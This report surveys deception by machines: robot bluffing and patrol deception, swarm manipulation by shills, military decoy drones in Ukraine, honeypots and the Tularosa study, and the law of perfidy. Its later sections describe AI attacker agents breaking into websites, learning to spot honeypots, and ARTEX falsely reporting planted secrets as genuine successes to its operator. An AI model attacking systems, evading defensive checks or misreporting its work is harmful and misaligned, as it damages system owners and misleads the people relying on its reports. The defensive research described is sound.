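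The calculation assumes that the opponent knows how common bluffing is. A new opponent may not know this, and may never find out if it never attacks. It could learn by attacking occasionally, but that is risky if most of the robots really are strong. Arkin acknowledges that his group's results mostly concern single deceptions, and that sustaining a deception would require much more sophisticated models of the target.

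Signals are harder to fake when they depend on something the sender must really have. In *Alarm calls as costly signals of antipredator vigilance*, Bergstrom and Lachmann (2001) analysed calls that prey use to signal to a predator that it has been seen. Such calls can be honest if the prey's sense of danger tracks the real chance that a predator is there, and if noticing the predator improves the prey's chance of escape. An intruder would have similar reasons to believe a guard robot's alarm if the robot had good sensors and was much harder to get past once alerted, but would soon learn to ignore an alarm that sounded at random.

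### Faking a larger patrol

A group can also bluff about its numbers. Talmor and Agmon (2017), in *On the Power and Limitations of Deception in Multi-Robot Adversarial Patrolling*, asked how many extra robots a patrol could pretend to have. In their model, *k* robots guard a closed perimeter of *N* segments, each covering one segment per time step. An intruder needs *t* steps to get through. If the robots keep moving in one direction and are no more than *t* segments apart, a robot will pass each intruder before it gets through. With fewer robots there are gaps, and an intruder who knows the schedule can enter just after a robot has gone by. The robots then do better to turn back at random, so the gaps are unpredictable.

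Now suppose the intruder can see only *W* of the segments, and the other *F* are hidden. The robots could bunch together in the visible part, or window, to suggest that they are equally close together all the way round. Talmor and Agmon proved that a steady patrol at uniform speed cannot maintain this deception indefinitely.

An example with ten robots on a perimeter of 100 segments, of which 20 are visible to the intruder, shows why. To pass for 16, the robots in the visible part must be 6.25 segments apart, which puts about three in view and leaves about seven hidden. Every 6.25 steps, one robot leaves view and another must replace it. The seven hidden robots can provide replacements for a little over 40 steps, but the first robot to leave needs 80 steps to travel round the hidden part and come back, so the replacements run out and the intruder sees a gap.

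The patrol can get around this by speeding up while it is out of sight. If the robots move *v* times faster there, they can pass for at most *Nvk* / (*F* + *Wv*) robots. But this requires better hardware or robots that normally travel well below their top speed.

Random patrols need no extra speed because a robot that often turns back tends to re-enter the window on the side where it left. The group therefore seldom needs a long run of new robots from the other side. Talmor and Agmon place a few robots just beyond each edge of the window, where they copy the moves of the robots in view and are ready to step in. At least one more robot wanders through the rest of the perimeter and fills vacancies.

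Sometimes chance still sends the visible robots too far in one direction. The group then temporarily replaces its random moves with a prepared sequence that brings each visible robot back to where it started, which gives the hidden ones time to regroup. The sequence contains nearly the same mixture of forward moves and turns as a random patrol, so an observer who counts turns sees nothing odd, but one with longer records might notice that the robots never make very long runs in one direction.

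This method can fake at most

2*Nk* / (*F* + 2*W*)

robots, the same number as a steady patrol that doubles its speed out of sight. For the example, the formula gives 2 × 100 × 10 / (80 + 40), or 16.7, so ten robots can pass for at most 16. The next table gives the limits for ten robots on 100 segments, rounded down.

| Visible segments | Random patrol, normal speed | Steady patrol, four times faster out of sight |
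|---|---|---|
| 5 | 19 | 34 |
| 20 | 16 | 25 |
| 50 | 13 | 16 |
| 80 | 11 | 11 |

A random patrol can never appear quite twice its real size, and it cannot appear any larger than it is if the intruder sees the whole perimeter. The method would therefore be close to useless against an opponent with a drone or a satellite overhead.

The deception really does leave the window better guarded, but it leaves the rest worse guarded. In the example, the seven or so hidden robots must guard 80 segments, so they are almost 12 segments apart on average instead of 10. That is a good tradeoff if the intruder will only enter where it can see, as Talmor and Agmon assume, but an intruder who tries the hidden part has better odds than against an honest patrol. They left the effect on detection there to later work.

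### Scarecrow robots

Talmor and Agmon's other method uses scarecrows, robots that look real but have no sensors and so can't detect anyone. They are cheaper than real robots and easier to maintain. If *k* real robots and *kₛ* scarecrows patrol at random, the chance of catching an intruder at the weakest points is *k* / (*k* + *kₛ*) times what the intruder expects. With ten real robots and five scarecrows, an intruder who expects a 60 per cent chance of being caught actually faces 40 per cent. The scarecrows' positions make no difference. Adding scarecrows also doesn't change which points are weakest, so an intruder who learned of them would still enter at the same place.

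A steady patrol has more to gain from scarecrows and more to lose. Suppose again that ten real robots patrol 100 segments, and that an intruder needs eight steps to get through. The real robots are ten segments apart, so in eight steps they pass about 80 of the segments, and an intruder that knows this will pick one of the other 20. With a scarecrow halfway along each gap, the patrol appears to have a robot every five segments, so every segment seems to be visited within eight steps. An intruder that tries anyway has no reason to prefer one segment to another, and about 80 per cent of the time it will pick one that a real robot is about to pass. But if it learns which robots are scarecrows, it can enter just after a real robot has passed and get through before the next real one arrives.

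The number of scarecrows also matters. With five instead of ten, the patrol still looks sealed, but keeping it evenly spaced puts the real robots about 13 segments apart in some places and 7 in others, so they pass only about 73 segments in eight steps. Talmor and Agmon generally recommend spreading the scarecrows as evenly as possible between the real robots.

In the model, when the total number of robots was fixed, detection rose with the share of real ones and was highest with no scarecrows. A scarecrow is therefore worth having only if it costs much less than a real robot or if it keeps intruders away. The model leaves out deterrence, because its intruder always attacks.

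### Hiding where the swarm is going

Opponents often care more about where a swarm is going than how large it is. *Deceptive Planning for Resource Allocation* (Chen, Savas and colleagues, 2022) studies a team that must divide itself among several goals in fixed proportions while an adversary watches and tries to guess the division. In the paper's example, half of the team goes to one goal and half to another, and a decoy plan replaces one of those goals with a third.

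The method starts from what the adversary would expect to see. For each possible division, the planners calculate the paths that an ordinary team would take, assuming that it mostly follows short routes but sometimes strays. They then compare the paths the team really takes with each set of expected paths, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

KL(*P* ‖ *Q*) = Σ *P*(*x*) log [*P*(*x*) / *Q*(*x*)].

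Here *P*(*x*) is the probability of path *x* under the team's actual plan, and *Q*(*x*) is its probability under one of the expected plans. The divergence is zero if the two probabilities are equal for every path, and it grows as the team takes paths that are unlikely under the expected plan.

To exaggerate, the team chooses paths that maximise KL(*P* ‖ *true*) − KL(*P* ‖ *decoy*), so that it looks as unlike the true plan and as much like the decoy as possible. If a move has a probability of 0.8 under the decoy plan and 0.2 under the true one, making it once multiplies the odds of the decoy over the true plan by 4, and making three such moves multiplies them by 64. To be ambiguous, the team minimises the largest of its divergences from the expected plans, which favours moves that fit all of them about equally well. In both cases the team deceives for a set number of steps and then heads for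 its real goals, so it always ends up divided as planned.

Chen, Savas and colleagues tested the plans on 320 people recruited online. Each person watched five sample paths unfold and guessed the two goals at several points, rating their confidence from 1 to 5. They scored points equal to their confidence if both guesses were right and half that if one was, and they lost points equal to their confidence if neither was. People scored lower against both deceptive plans than against the honest one, especially before step 16 of 20. Exaggeration misled them more than ambiguity did.

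Warning people that the team might deceive them made no consistent difference. People can't know from a warning alone which way to correct their guess. Each participant also saw only one kind of plan, so nobody could learn its patterns over repeated rounds, which is how the opponent in the bluffing calculation would learn when not to trust a signal.

People in the study also expected the team to go to goals near its starting point, so even an honest route to distant goals misled them. A planner could exploit this bias. The result was similar when the experimenters mirrored the map, which suggests that people were not simply favouring one side of the screen.

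By the last step, nearly everyone could see where the team was going. The deception helps only if the opponent has to commit its forces before then. A defender that can hold a reserve until the paths diverge loses much less.

Groups of agents can also learn to hide a goal. In *Learning Complex Multi-Agent Policies in Presence of an Adversary*, Ghiya and Sycara (2020) trained two or three simulated agents to cover a set of sites while hiding which one was the real target. The adversary always headed for the site that an agent was closest to. Agents rewarded for deception from the start learned nothing sensible, so Ghiya and Sycara first taught them to cover the sites and then added a reward for keeping the adversary away from the target. The agent assigned to the target learned to stand a short distance from it.

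With two agents, raising the weight on deception from 0.1 to 0.4 cut the average number of times the adversary chose the target from 19.8 to 11.6. But the time the agents spent properly covering the sites also fell, from 38.5 steps per episode to 14.4. The last increase, from 0.3 to 0.4, was the worst trade-off, because it lowered the adversary's count by only about three and halved the time on site. At 0.5, training failed. A swarm with other work to do has to keep the weight well below the level that confuses the opponent most. This adversary was also easy to fool, since it followed a single fixed rule. An adversary that noticed an agent hovering near an empty-looking site might learn to go there.

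### When the swarm is the mark

An opponent can exploit the local rules that let a swarm act together. If robots follow their neighbours, the opponent can lead them away by placing a few of its own robots among them. In *Wolves in Sheep's Clothing*, Pettinati, Arkin and Krishnan simulated this with shills, agents that pose as ordinary group members to lead the group astray.

The marks wandered until they saw enough other robots moving fast, and then joined them. Each mark had its own threshold for how many robots were enough. In the main experiment, a hostile leader tried to draw twelve marks, with thresholds from one to seven, to a place 200 metres away. The median share of marks it brought there was zero when it worked alone, 42 per cent with one shill, and 100 per cent with two.

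In principle, the leader alone could have set all twelve marks moving. The mark with a threshold of one would follow the leader, the two with a threshold of two would follow that pair, and so on. But each mark could see only robots within a certain distance, and the chain depended on the first mark noticing the leader and keeping up. When two shills joined the leader, three fast robots set off together, which was enough to start five of the twelve marks at once.

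Shills made no significant difference when every mark had a threshold of one or two, because the leader could usually bring most of the marks by itself. They also failed when a large obstacle stood in the way, because they lost sight of the leader behind it and the flock stalled. Shills that were too strongly attracted to the flock were little use, because the flock's pull cancelled the leader's and the group tended to stop just short of its destination.

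Higher thresholds protected the marks from a lone leader, but two shills among twelve marks were enough to overcome that protection. Raising the thresholds further would also make the swarm slower to follow a genuine leader, or to flee when one member spots a threat. Verifying neighbours' identities would help more than counting neighbours, unless the enemy has captured a robot with valid credentials.

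A false trail can mislead robots that never meet the intruder that laid it. Ants mark the way to food with pheromone, a scent that other ants follow and reinforce, and engineers have copied this with marks that robots leave on a shared map or on beacons. If each mark loses a fraction ρ of its strength per step, and an intruder adds *d* units per step to a trail that leads nowhere, the trail's strength settles at *d*/ρ. Slower fading (a lower ρ) lets a swarm remember a good route, but it also makes the false trail stronger and longer-lasting. Once the intruder has gone, the trail's strength halves in about seven steps at ρ = 0.1 and in about 69 at ρ = 0.01.

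The damage a false trail does depends on when the robots add their own marks. If they mark a route only on the way back from a find, no robot reinforces the false trail, and the intruder has to keep renewing it. If they also mark on the way out, every robot that follows the trail makes it more attractive to the next. Robots that come back empty-handed could cancel the trail with a warning mark, but an intruder that can forge trail marks could probably forge warnings too, and put them on the routes that lead to something.

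## What has deception by machines achieved in war and in network defence?

Outside the laboratory, most machines that deceive are decoys. People have designed and placed nearly all of them, in war and on computer networks, and software has chosen the deception in only a few recent network experiments. Roff asked about deception that a system learns for itself, so the long record of decoys offers only indirect evidence on her question.

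### How decoys use up weapons

Suppose an attacker has 10 missiles, and each destroys the target it is aimed at. If the defender has 10 rocket launchers in the open, the attacker can destroy them all. If the defender adds 30 decoys that the attacker cannot tell from launchers, only one target in four is real, and the expected loss falls to 2.5 launchers. If the attacker recognises 20 of the decoys, half of the remaining 20 targets are real, and the expected loss rises to 5.

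In general, *M* missiles fired at *R* launchers and *D* unrecognised decoys destroy on average

*MR* / (*R* + *D*)

launchers, as long as there are at least as many targets as missiles. The first few decoys save the most. Ten decoys cut the expected loss from 10 to 5, the next twenty cut it only to 2.5, and it would take 90 to bring it down to 1. For the same reason, the last decoys that an attacker learns to recognise help it most. Once it has recognised 20 of the 30, recognising the other ten raises the expected loss from 5 launchers to 10.

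The attacker could also fire at everything, but it would then need 40 missiles instead of 10. A crew that shoots at a decoy also reveals its own position, as Robitaille (2025) points out in a paper for Finabel, an organisation of European army commanders.

Robitaille puts the price of a conventional decoy at €30,000 to €150,000. At €100,000 each, the 30 decoys in the example cost €3 million and save 7.5 launchers, so they pay for themselves if a launcher is worth more than €400,000. But decoys have to be convincing, with the right shape, heat and radar signature, and they have to stand where a real weapon would. During the 1999 Kosovo war, the Serbian army put some of its decoys, which included inflatable bridges, in places without roads.

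Some older evidence suggests that decoys work. A US Army manual that Robitaille quotes reports studies from the 1980s and 1990s in which camouflage, concealment and decoys greatly reduced the number of correct attacks on targets. The Chinese military claims that decoys can raise survival by up to 40 per cent, but Robitaille gives no data for this figure.

Whaley, whose definition of deception Roff used, studied 124 battles fought between 1914 and 1969. *Thinking Through Deception on the Electromagnetic Spectrum* (Posey and Zesinger, 2025) reports his finding that attackers who used neither deception nor surprise inflicted 1.1 casualties for each one they suffered. The ratio was 1.3 with deception alone, 2.0 with surprise alone and 6.3 with both. Deception therefore seems to help mainly when it produces surprise, which Whaley thought it did at least 80 per cent of the time. These ratios probably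 overstate deception's effect, because a commander with time to plan a deception also has time to prepare the attack.

### Decoys on the ground in Ukraine

Posey and Zesinger report that Ukrainian forces confused Russian forces with rudimentary decoys in 2022 and have since moved to decoys that imitate a weapon on several kinds of sensor. The Snake Island Institute, a Ukrainian research group, describes footage from Russian sources of a strike drone hitting a decoy of an M777 howitzer. Ukraine benefited because Russia used up a drone without hitting a real gun or crew. But we can't tell from single videos how often this happens, and neither side has much reason to publish its failures.

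The institute also reports that drone crews now compare several sensors, study heat patterns and use image-recognition software to pick out decoys, while the decoys have become more realistic and some can move. It considers fully automated detection still out of reach, so human judgement remains decisive in spotting decoys. People on both sides also choose which deceptions to use.

### Decoy drones

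Russia also uses decoys to attack. Its main long-range drone is the Shahed, a one-way attack drone of Iranian design that it builds under the name Geran. Russia launches it alongside the Gerbera and the Parodiya, which imitate the Shahed but are made of polystyrene foam over a plywood frame. Sutea (2026), in *Shahed is evolving threat that will keep haunting Ukraine*, estimates that such a decoy costs around $10,000. Frontliner's *Over 8,000 drones a month* gives only $2,000 to $3,000 for a Gerbera, and $50,000 to $70,000 for a Shahed. Even if a decoy costs $10,000, a Shahed costs at least five times as much.

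An example with invented numbers shows what Russia can gain from decoys. Suppose a city's defenders can shoot down 80 drones in one night. If Russia sends 60 Shaheds, none gets through. If it adds 40 decoys that the defenders cannot tell from Shaheds, the defenders shoot down 80 of the 100 drones, including 48 Shaheds on average, and 12 Shaheds get through. At Sutea's price, the decoys cost about as much as seven more Shaheds, which the defenders would also have shot down. But if the defenders can shoot down 100 drones, no Shahed gets through and the decoys only use up ammunition.

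Decoys have made up a large share of Russian drone launches. In March 2025, the Institute for Science and International Security's *Updated Analysis of Russian Shahed 136 Deployment Against Ukraine* estimated that only about a third of the drones were real Shaheds, but called the number extremely uncertain. By October, a Ukrainian air force spokesman put the split at 60 per cent Shaheds and 40 per cent decoys, according to Ukrinform's *Russians use about 60% of Shahed drones, 40% of decoy drones*.

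The table below shows how the share has changed since. The December figures come from Anokhin's *December 2025 Updated Analysis of Russian Shahed-type UAVs Deployment Against Ukraine* (2026), the February figures from the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung (2026), a German political foundation, and the April figures from the Institute for Science and International Security's *Monthly Analysis Of Russian Shahed 136 Deployment Against Ukraine* (2026). The October total is the air force's, as reported in The Kyiv Independent's *Russia adapts decoy drone for one-way attacks*. The number of strike drones in October is the General Staff's, as reported in UA.News' *Defense forces shot down more than 4,800 Russian drones in October 2026* (2026).

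| Month | Drones launched | Strike drones | Decoys and other types |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 5,131 | 3,065 | 40% |
| February 2026 | 5,059 | about 3,190 | 37% |
| April 2026 | 6,583 | 4,335 | 34% |
| October 2026 | about 8,740 | 6,473 | about 26% |

The October share is the least certain, because it combines counts from two bodies. It also does not reflect a change in the mix of drones. Russia launched more than 4,000 fast jet-powered drones that month, which slow foam decoys cannot imitate. If nearly all of these were strike drones, close to half of the 4,740 propeller-driven drones were decoys or other types. Decoys were probably as common as before among the slow drones they resemble.

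More recent figures give only an upper limit on the share of decoys. According to LB.ua's *Генштаб* (2026), Russia launched over 1,900 drones between 22 and 28 November 2026, of which 1,126 were jet-powered, so decoys made up at most about 40 per cent.

Decoys also make air-defence statistics harder to interpret. In that November week, Ukraine stopped 91 per cent of ordinary Shaheds and decoys taken together. This figure includes destroyed decoys as successes for the defenders, even though a decoy that draws fire has served its purpose. The General Staff's October count, which covers only strike drones, gives a lower rate of 75 per cent, though jet-powered drones account for much of the difference.

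### When the decoy carries a warhead

In the launcher example, the defender lost some protection whenever the attacker recognised a decoy. Russia limits that loss by arming some of its decoys. Sutea reports that a growing share of them carry small warheads, so that crews can't tell in time whether a drone is a decoy or a threat. Even a crew that identifies a Gerbera may therefore have to shoot it down. The Kyiv Independent reports that an enlarged version, the Gerbera-2, carries 25 kilograms of explosive and can fly 1,200 kilometres, which makes it an attack drone in its own right.

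Russia has also mixed real and false threats on the Shahed itself. In late 2025, observers first saw a Shahed carrying an R-60, a missile for shooting down aircraft. Kyiv Post's *Russia Fits Fake Missiles on Shahed Drones to Mislead Ukrainian Defenses* reports that Russia later fitted others with mock-ups. Serhii Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian specialist in military radio, expected many interceptor units to chase such an "important" target. Like the weak robot's bluff in the previous section, the fake missile works because some of the threats are real.

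Ukraine also launches decoys at Russia to make Russian batteries switch on their radars and use up missiles. Dagens' *Russia faces a new challenge as Ukraine reveals clever strategy* relays a CNN interview with a Ukrainian commander who said his forces had launched hundreds of decoys, some empty and some armed. Ukraine reportedly has jet-powered decoys that look like cruise or ballistic missiles on radar. This account is second-hand and comes from a party to the war, so it is better evidence of the method than of its success.

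### What the decoy drones achieved

None of these figures shows how many interceptors Russia's decoys drew or how many more Shaheds got through because of them. Frontliner reports that Russia planned to build about 50,000 decoys in 2026, alongside about 60,000 attack drones. Russian commanders evidently think decoys are worth having, but the plan doesn't show how well they work.

The events of 2026 suggest that crowding the sky with slow drones gains an attacker less when the defender can easily shoot them down in large numbers. Ukraine built 100,000 interceptor drones in 2025, according to Sutea, and they accounted for 70 per cent of the Shaheds destroyed in January 2026. *Russia's faster Shaheds could rival ballistic missiles this winter* (Moskalenko, 2026) reports that Ukrainian drone crews see Ukraine's improvement as the main reason Russia turned to jet-powered drones in summer 2026.

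The new drones may also serve as a distraction. Channel 24's *Реактивные "Герани" вместо роев дронов* (2026) reports an analysis by the Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, which found that Russia had replaced raids of 600 to 1,000 drones with raids of 150 to 300. The faster drones were meant to overload Ukraine's air defences and open the way for ballistic missiles. The analysts expected that Russia might return to massed raids once Ukraine could stop the jet-powered drones.

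People made all of these adaptations. A Gerbera deceives by its shape and radar echo, which don't change in flight, so each decoy is static on the scale described at the start of this report. The campaign as a whole is adaptive because Russian engineers and commanders changed the decoys and tactics over months as Ukraine responded. An adaptive swarm would have to make some of those changes itself, and these accounts contain no evidence that Russian or Ukrainian decoys do.

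### Simulating a larger force

Uncrewed systems can also make a force appear where there is none. *The Future of Deception in War* (Ryan and Singer, 2025) describes a Ukrainian attack near the village of Lyptsi in December 2024. Drones first dropped loudspeakers behind the Russian lines to play recordings of Ukrainian voices, suggesting that soldiers were there. Dozens of ground robots then attacked elsewhere, clearing mines and firing machine guns, while small attack drones supported them from above. The robots took a section of trench without any Ukrainian soldier crossing the front line.

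The Ukrainian soldiers clearly benefited, but mostly because robots went in their place. Ryan and Singer do not say how many Russians the voices drew away. The Russians had also never faced an attack like this, so it might have surprised them even without the recordings. The machines only delivered a deception that people had planned.

The US Navy has a more ambitious project called NEMESIS, short for Netted Emulation of Multi-Element Signature against Integrated Sensors. Robitaille says it is meant to flood an enemy's sensors with false signals so that the enemy sends its forces to the wrong places. His account is second-hand and gives no test results, so this report treats it as an unconfirmed claim.

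Operation Bolo, which the American pilot Robin Olds planned in 1967, is an older case of deception by false signals. F-4 fighters posed as F-105 bombers, the usual targets of North Vietnam's MiG-21s, by copying the bombers' radio chatter and carrying the same electronic jamming pods. Posey and Zesinger report that the Americans shot down seven aircraft and lost none, and that the North Vietnamese air force did not fly for four months. Olds made his force look weaker than it was so that the enemy would attack it, and the deception worked because he knew what the enemy expected to see.

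Robitaille also writes that AI makes it possible for swarms of decoys to respond to changing battlefield conditions by themselves, for instance by simulating an approaching helicopter force. This is close to what Roff had in mind, but Robitaille names no swarm that has done it in combat or in a test.

Such a swarm would also fit poorly with how armies now organise deception. American doctrine, as Ryan and Singer summarise it, requires central planning, so that every unit tells the enemy the same story and no deception interferes with another operation. Units may carry out their parts independently if they keep to the plan. A swarm that invented its own ruse could contradict the plan, or draw enemy fire towards friendly troops it had no data on. A commander could avoid this by fixing the false story in advance and letting the swarm choose only how to act it out.

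### Honeypots and decoy hosts

A honeypot is a computer, service or file that a defender puts on a network for intruders to find. Legitimate users have no reason to touch it, so anyone who does is probably an intruder, and false alarms are rare. A decoy host is a honeypot that looks like another machine on the network. It raises the alarm and also wastes the intruder's time. Defenders also plant honeytokens, such as false passwords, so that they can identify a thief who later tries to use them.

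A simple honeypot, or decoy, that only answers scans is safe to run, but every attempt to break into it fails, which may make an intruder suspicious. A real computer with real weaknesses is more convincing, but an intruder who takes it over might use it to attack others. Bridges, Muñoz and Henriksson (2025), in *SoK*, describe this trade-off as a long-standing paradox in honeypot design, which language models were expected to resolve. A model can imitate a computer's replies without giving the intruder a real computer to take over.

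### The Tularosa study

The best evidence on human attackers comes from the Tularosa study. It recruited red-teamers, professionals whom organisations pay to attack their own networks. Ferguson-Walter, Shade and colleagues, who designed it, believed it was the largest study of its kind on this group (*The Tularosa study*). The main results appear in *Examining the Efficacy of Decoy-based and Psychological Cyber Deception* (Ferguson-Walter, Major and colleagues, 2021).

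The experiment divided participants into four groups, according to whether their network contained decoys and whether they read that "There may be deception on the network." The analysis covered 123 of the 139 participants. Each participant worked alone for a day on a copy of the same simulated network, with instructions to gather as much useful information as possible. The network had 50 real machines and, for two of the groups, 50 decoys that answered scans almost exactly as real machines would but could not be broken into.

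| | No decoys, not told | No decoys, told | Decoys, not told | Decoys, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 35 | 28 | 30 | 30 |
| Successful break-ins reported, average | 8.4 | 4.8 | 2.3 | 1.9 |
| Alerts for EternalBlue attacks on real machines, average | 3.87 | 3.82 | 2.90 | 0.87 |

EternalBlue is a well-known attack on Windows computers, and several machines on the network had been left open to it. Participants reported significantly fewer successful break-ins when there were decoys. The size of the drop is uncertain, because the paper also gives a combined average of 1.4 for the two decoy groups, which is lower than either group's own average. The number of participants who copied valuable files out of the network fell from 13 to 6, which narrowly missed statistical significance.

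The participants had great difficulty telling decoys from real machines. In the groups with decoys, 52 per cent of the commands that included a machine's address were directed at decoys. Half the machines were decoys, so choosing at random would have given about the same result. Only one person correctly identified any decoys, and he also mistook several real machines for decoys.

When the number of targets doubled, the number of real machines attacked per participant fell from about 32 to about 23, which is less than the halving predicted by the launcher formula. One likely reason is that a failed attack on a computer loses the attacker only some time, whereas a missile can be fired only once. Decoys on a network slow an intruder down, but an intruder with more than a day may still reach the real machines.

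The alarms may be more useful to the defender than the delay. Every participant who faced decoys set off at least one decoy alert before reporting a successful break-in on a real machine, so a security team watching the alerts would have had a chance to intervene each time. But the experiment had no live defenders, so it doesn't show how often a team would have stopped the attack.

### Does it help to tell the attacker?

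Decoys can work even when attackers have been warned about deception. In the Tularosa study, the participants who had decoys and knew that there might be deception made the least progress on several measures. They aimed a common attack tool at twice as many decoys as those who had not been told (3.4 on average against 1.7), and they touched their first decoy after 12 minutes instead of 21. Ferguson-Walter and colleagues think the warned participants went looking for the deception and wasted time on it.

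Some of the evidence points the other way, since only 11 of the participants who had been told about the decoys tried to log in to one, compared with 22 of those who had not. Ferguson-Walter and colleagues take this as another sign of slower progress, but it could equally mean that the warning made people more careful about what they tried to enter. The safest conclusion is that the warning did not make the decoys useless. Knowing that some machines are fake doesn't help people much if they can't tell which ones. Similarly, warning people about deceptive routes made no consistent difference in the study by Chen, Savas and colleagues.

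A warning without decoys had no statistically significant effect. A few people in that group blamed their failures on deception that wasn't there, and one wrote of spending most of the day "going down rabbit holes". The simulated network was unusually tidy, so they had few oddities to be suspicious of. A warning without decoys might be more effective on a real network, which has mistakes and forgotten machines, but this has not been shown.

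Some of the smaller effects may also be due to chance, because the analysis compared the groups on many measures and left out pairwise comparisons that showed no significant difference. Red-teamers face no punishment if caught, and most of those in the study said their usual jobs last a week or more. The measured benefits to the network's owner were early alarms and a day of slower progress by a skilled attacker. People chose and placed the decoys, which only answered scans.

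### Decoys against AI attackers

In July 2026 a developer released ARTEX, an open-source program in which several AI agents attack computer systems together. Criminals and spies were using it by late August. In *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents*, Roh, Ryu and colleagues (2026) note that such attackers can go from initial access to a full break-in within hours, possibly before a defender can fix the flaw. They therefore tested whether a language model could plan a deception that protects a website even when the attack on it works.

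The defence has two stages. Before any attack, one AI agent reads the website's source code and lists up to ten places where an attacker would probably try to get in. A second agent then designs lures, such as fake pages and false passwords. Both agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8, a language model made by Anthropic.

During an attack, a router made of ordinary fixed code monitors each visitor's requests. If a visitor takes a lure or sends something harmful to one of the listed places, the router treats that visitor as an attacker and sends all of its later requests to what Roh and colleagues call the shadow, an isolated copy of the website with a fake secret inside. The attacker can then break into the shadow without touching the real site.

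The next table gives the number of real websites the attacker compromised. The last column shows the results when a language model also added new lures during the attack and the router followed some extra rules.

| Attacker and websites | No defence | Lures planned beforehand | Lures also added during the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8, 40 sites used to design the defence | 26 | 5 | 1 |
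| ARTEX, the same 40 sites | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| ARTEX, 20 new sites | 15 | 0 | 0 |

These effects are large, and the last row shows that they also held on sites the designers had not seen. The zeros are less certain than they look, because each site faced only one attack per condition and nine of the 40 original sites had no valid ARTEX run with planned lures. For the 30 sites that ARTEX had compromised when they were undefended and that had a valid run with planned lures, the true rate of compromise with these lures could plausibly be as high as 11.6 per cent.

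The defence redirected many of the attacks to the shadow, where they still worked. With planned lures, ARTEX broke into the shadow on 14 of the 40 original sites and 12 of the 20 new ones.

It is harder to say how much of the protection came from deception, because Roh and colleagues did not test a router that only blocked visitors once it had recognised them as attackers. Such a router might have protected the real sites just as well. The lures did help the router recognise attackers. In the 51 valid ARTEX runs with planned lures, a lure exposed the attacker in 23, and an attack on one of the listed places did so in the other 28. Lures are most useful when the planning agent has overlooked the real flaw, as it did on 17 of the 39 original sites for which it made a plan. ARTEX had broken into six of those 17 sites when they had no defence. The router caught it in time on all six, though on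 one of them only after ARTEX had sent more than 31,000 requests to an address that didn't exist.

Planning cost roughly $2 and took 7 to 16 minutes per site. The risk to ordinary visitors seems low, but the evidence is limited. A program that imitated a harmless visitor by following links never reached the fake site in 117 runs, but it did not log in, search or upload anything. A real customer whom the router mistook for an attacker would stay on the fake site, because the router never sends anyone back.

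### Letting software choose the lures

This is one of the few tests in which software chose the deception. People decided that the system should deceive attackers and defined what counted as an attack, while the model chose which lies to tell. It did so before the attack, so people could have inspected its choices.

Roh and colleagues found no significant improvement when a model also invented lures during the attack, as Roff's network agents might. Opus compromised one site instead of five, but that difference could be due to chance. It could also be due to the extra rules for the router, since the model added its lures only after the attacker was already on the shadow. Against ARTEX, the planned lures had left no room for improvement. On this evidence, a defender would have little reason to give up the chance to check lures before using them.

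Two other systems from 2026 also respond to the attacker as it works. AgentSnare adds fake files and services based on what the attacker has done so far, and AgentTrap gives fake answers that build on one another, as *Say Shibboleth* (2026) explains. Roh and colleagues report that no attacker exploited the real target on any of AgentSnare's 15 test sites in up to three attempts each, while AgentTrap lowered the success rate of attacks only from 95.8 to 79.2 per cent. The tests differed, so these results aren't directly comparable. In both systems, the attacker could still reach the real flaw, so the defence worked only as long as the attacker pursued the bait instead.

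### What AI attackers tell their operators

An AI attacker that is fooled by a lure can also mislead its operator. With the defence in place, ARTEX reported a planted secret as genuine on 30 of 120 tasks, and in 20 of those cases it had not broken into anything, even on the shadow. Its operator would have received a false report of success. The defender benefits because the site is safe and the operator may waste time on a worthless password or stop looking.

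In five reports, ARTEX called one item a decoy but presented another planted secret as real. Opus 4.8 never submitted a planted secret in 80 runs, but it had different instructions and recorded its findings differently, so the comparison is weak evidence of which model is easier to fool.

Both of these attackers were told to be sceptical of convenient shortcuts, but neither had a procedure for detecting deception. *Say Shibboleth* reports that another AI attacker identified common honeypots in 97 per cent of cases when its instructions described what to look for, compared with 19 per cent without those instructions. The attackers also never changed their identity, and the router would have treated one that did as a new visitor. The benefit in these tests may therefore shrink as attackers adapt, as the value of slow decoy drones seems to have done in Ukraine.

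Pappa and Williams (2026), in *The Agentic AI Army That Never Was*, suggest that a defender could mislead attackers by planting signs of a large swarm of AI defenders that doesn't exist, much like the patrol that pretends to have more robots than it does. They argue that the fictional swarm might influence attackers more than a real one would, but they support this with anecdotes from their own work, not a controlled comparison.

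## Which deceptions does the law of war allow, and can a learning system keep to them?

The law of war permits most of the deceptions described so far. Foam drones that pass for Shaheds, recorded voices behind enemy lines and a fictional army of AI defenders all mislead an enemy about military facts, and commanders are allowed to do that. The main limit is Article 37 of *Additional Protocol I* (1977), a treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions and whose text the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) publishes.

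### Perfidy and ruses

Article 37 prohibits killing, injuring or capturing an adversary by perfidy. A breach has four elements:

1. An act invites the adversary's confidence.
2. The act aims to make him believe that the law of war entitles him to protection, or obliges him to protect someone else.
3. The deceiver intends to betray that confidence.
4. The betrayal kills or injures the adversary, or leads to his capture.

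A soldier who waves a white flag and then shoots the enemies who come to accept his surrender meets all four conditions. The Protocol's other examples are pretending to be wounded, sick, or a civilian, and using the emblems or uniforms of the United Nations or a neutral state to claim protection.

The same article permits ruses of war, which are acts that mislead an enemy, or induce him to act recklessly, without inviting his confidence in legal protection or breaking any other rule of the law of war. It lists camouflage, decoys, mock operations and misinformation as examples. Roff's swarm, which learns to escape detection, therefore starts with a lawful form of deception. Operation Bolo was also a ruse, because the F-4s posed as other American warplanes, which the enemy was free to shoot down.

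Similar deceptions can be lawful or unlawful. A soldier who pretends to be badly wounded and then opens fire exploits the protection that the law gives to the wounded. A drone that fakes a crash is probably using a lawful ruse, because the law does not protect broken machines.

The fourth element leaves gaps. A false surrender falls outside the wording if the shots miss and nobody is harmed. *The Case for Attempted Perfidy* (Corn, 2023) argues for a rule against attempts as well. According to the Lieber Institute's *AI-on-AI Perfidy and the Law of Armed Conflict* (White, Kwik and Velenczei, 2026), the United States and Israel, which are not parties to the treaty, dispute the scope of the harm threshold. Criminal law is narrower. According to the Case Matrix Network, which publishes commentary on international crimes, the Statute of the International Criminal Court covers treacherous killing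 and wounding but not capture, and no international court had yet decided a case on this crime. The ban does apply in civil wars. The Case Matrix Network cites a 1995 decision by the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, which relied partly on a Nigerian ruling that rebels must not pose as civilians during military operations.

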